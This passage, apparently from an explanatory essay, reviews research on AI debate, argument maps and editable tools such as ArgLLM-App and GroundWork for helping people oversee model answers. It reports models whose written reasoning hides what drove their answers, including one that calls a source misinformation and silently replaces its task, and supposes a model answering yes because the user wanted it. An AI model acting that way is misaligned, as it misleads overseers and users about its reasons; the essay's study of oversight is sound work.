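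Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed with a single advisor (51.3% to 48.8%).

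This supports the earlier result less strongly than it seems to. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the advisor group, so the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, and 57.6% is not clearly better. The debate group also started well below 50%, which may have been partly bad luck, so some of its rise may not be due to the debate.

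Combining several people's judgments looked more promising. When the researchers weighted judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Averaging judgments also helped the intelligence analysts more than a structured method did. An organisation might therefore gain more from using a few independent overseers than from giving one overseer a better display.

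### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A map or a debate can show that an argument is bad, but not that the argument is the reason for the model's answer. The model's stated reasons might have played no part in producing its answer, just as the resident's might have played no part in forming her belief.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how a model decided. It suggests replacing a step with its opposite to see whether the answer changes. For example, researchers could change "inspectors found no cracks in the reactor vessel" to "inspectors found cracks" in a model's reasoning. If the model still concludes that the plant is safe, the inspection did not influence its answer.

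Other tests suggest the problem is common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which models' written reasoning disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a comparison of 12 models with downloadable weights, whose reasoning was faithful 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows two ways a model's stated reasoning can mislead an overseer. Models were told to stay faithful to a source document but sometimes departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss how the document was organised and never mention the departure. A Claude model more often argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. That reasoning looks responsible, but a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction can't tell that the model has replaced the task. An argument map of either text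 would look orderly but leave out what the overseer most needed to know.

GPT-5.4 made Graphionale's maps by building a case for an answer it was given, so they were not meant to show how a model reached its answer. In a check of 60 maps that argued for wrong answers, half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence and 43% contained false or invented evidence. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than the faults in a case it builds for an answer it was given.

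How much this matters depends on the question. If every step in a logic puzzle is valid, the answer is right however the model arrived at it. But the resident can't check the inspection records herself and has to trust the model to choose them fairly. If the model said yes because her wording suggested she wanted a yes, the map would contain only engineering reasons, and she could examine every one without finding the cause of the answer.

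### Maps that people can change

Some designers address part of this problem by calculating the answer from the map. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool for yes-or-no claims, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A language model writes an equal number of supporting and opposing arguments, and the tool scores them and the claim from 0 to 1, as OmouAI does. Users can change any argument's strength or add their own arguments, and the tool recalculates the result.

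Take the DF-QuAD formula again, which this tool also offers. Suppose the claim that the plant can run safely for ten more years starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an objection of strength 0.6:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

If anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, the answer is yes. Now suppose the resident thinks that the objection deserves 0.9. It outweighs the support, and the claim loses strength:

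0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45

The answer is now no, and she can see exactly why it changed. The map determines the result, though the strengths the model initially assigned remain unexplained. But the formula gives the same result whether she raised the objection to 0.9 because she knows something about the plant or because she wants it closed. Dejl and colleagues describe the tool without testing it on users, so nobody knows whether people would use the controls to correct the model's mistakes or to get the answer they prefer.

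*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate tool for professionals who work with many documents. It sorts the documents' contents into Toulmin's categories and links each piece to its source. The model can suggest changes to the user's argument, but they take effect only if the user accepts them.

In one of the researchers' own demonstrations, a user examines whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The tool finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the one large clinical trial found no added benefit. The case depends on the implicit premise that results in mice carry over to people. Once the map shows that premise, the user can reject it and limit the claim to mice.

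Four experts, in consulting, business, law and immunology, watched a demonstration of the tool and compared it with their own work. They recognised its categories but said that a piece of evidence's place in an argument does not determine its weight. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings. This is close to Hahn's complaint about Toulmin's scheme, and it means that a count of 16 to four can mislead. The consultant came to understand documents by sorting through them, and worried that a tool that did the sorting might take that understanding away.

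The sessions tested whether the tool made sense to professionals, not whether it improved their judgments. No one has tested either tool by comparing people who edit a model's map, people who only read it, and people who see plain text. Wang and colleagues name editable maps as a next step, and their logic puzzles would suit such a trial because each has a right answer. But nobody has a stake in those answers, so the trial would also need questions like the resident's, where people want the model to be right or wrong.
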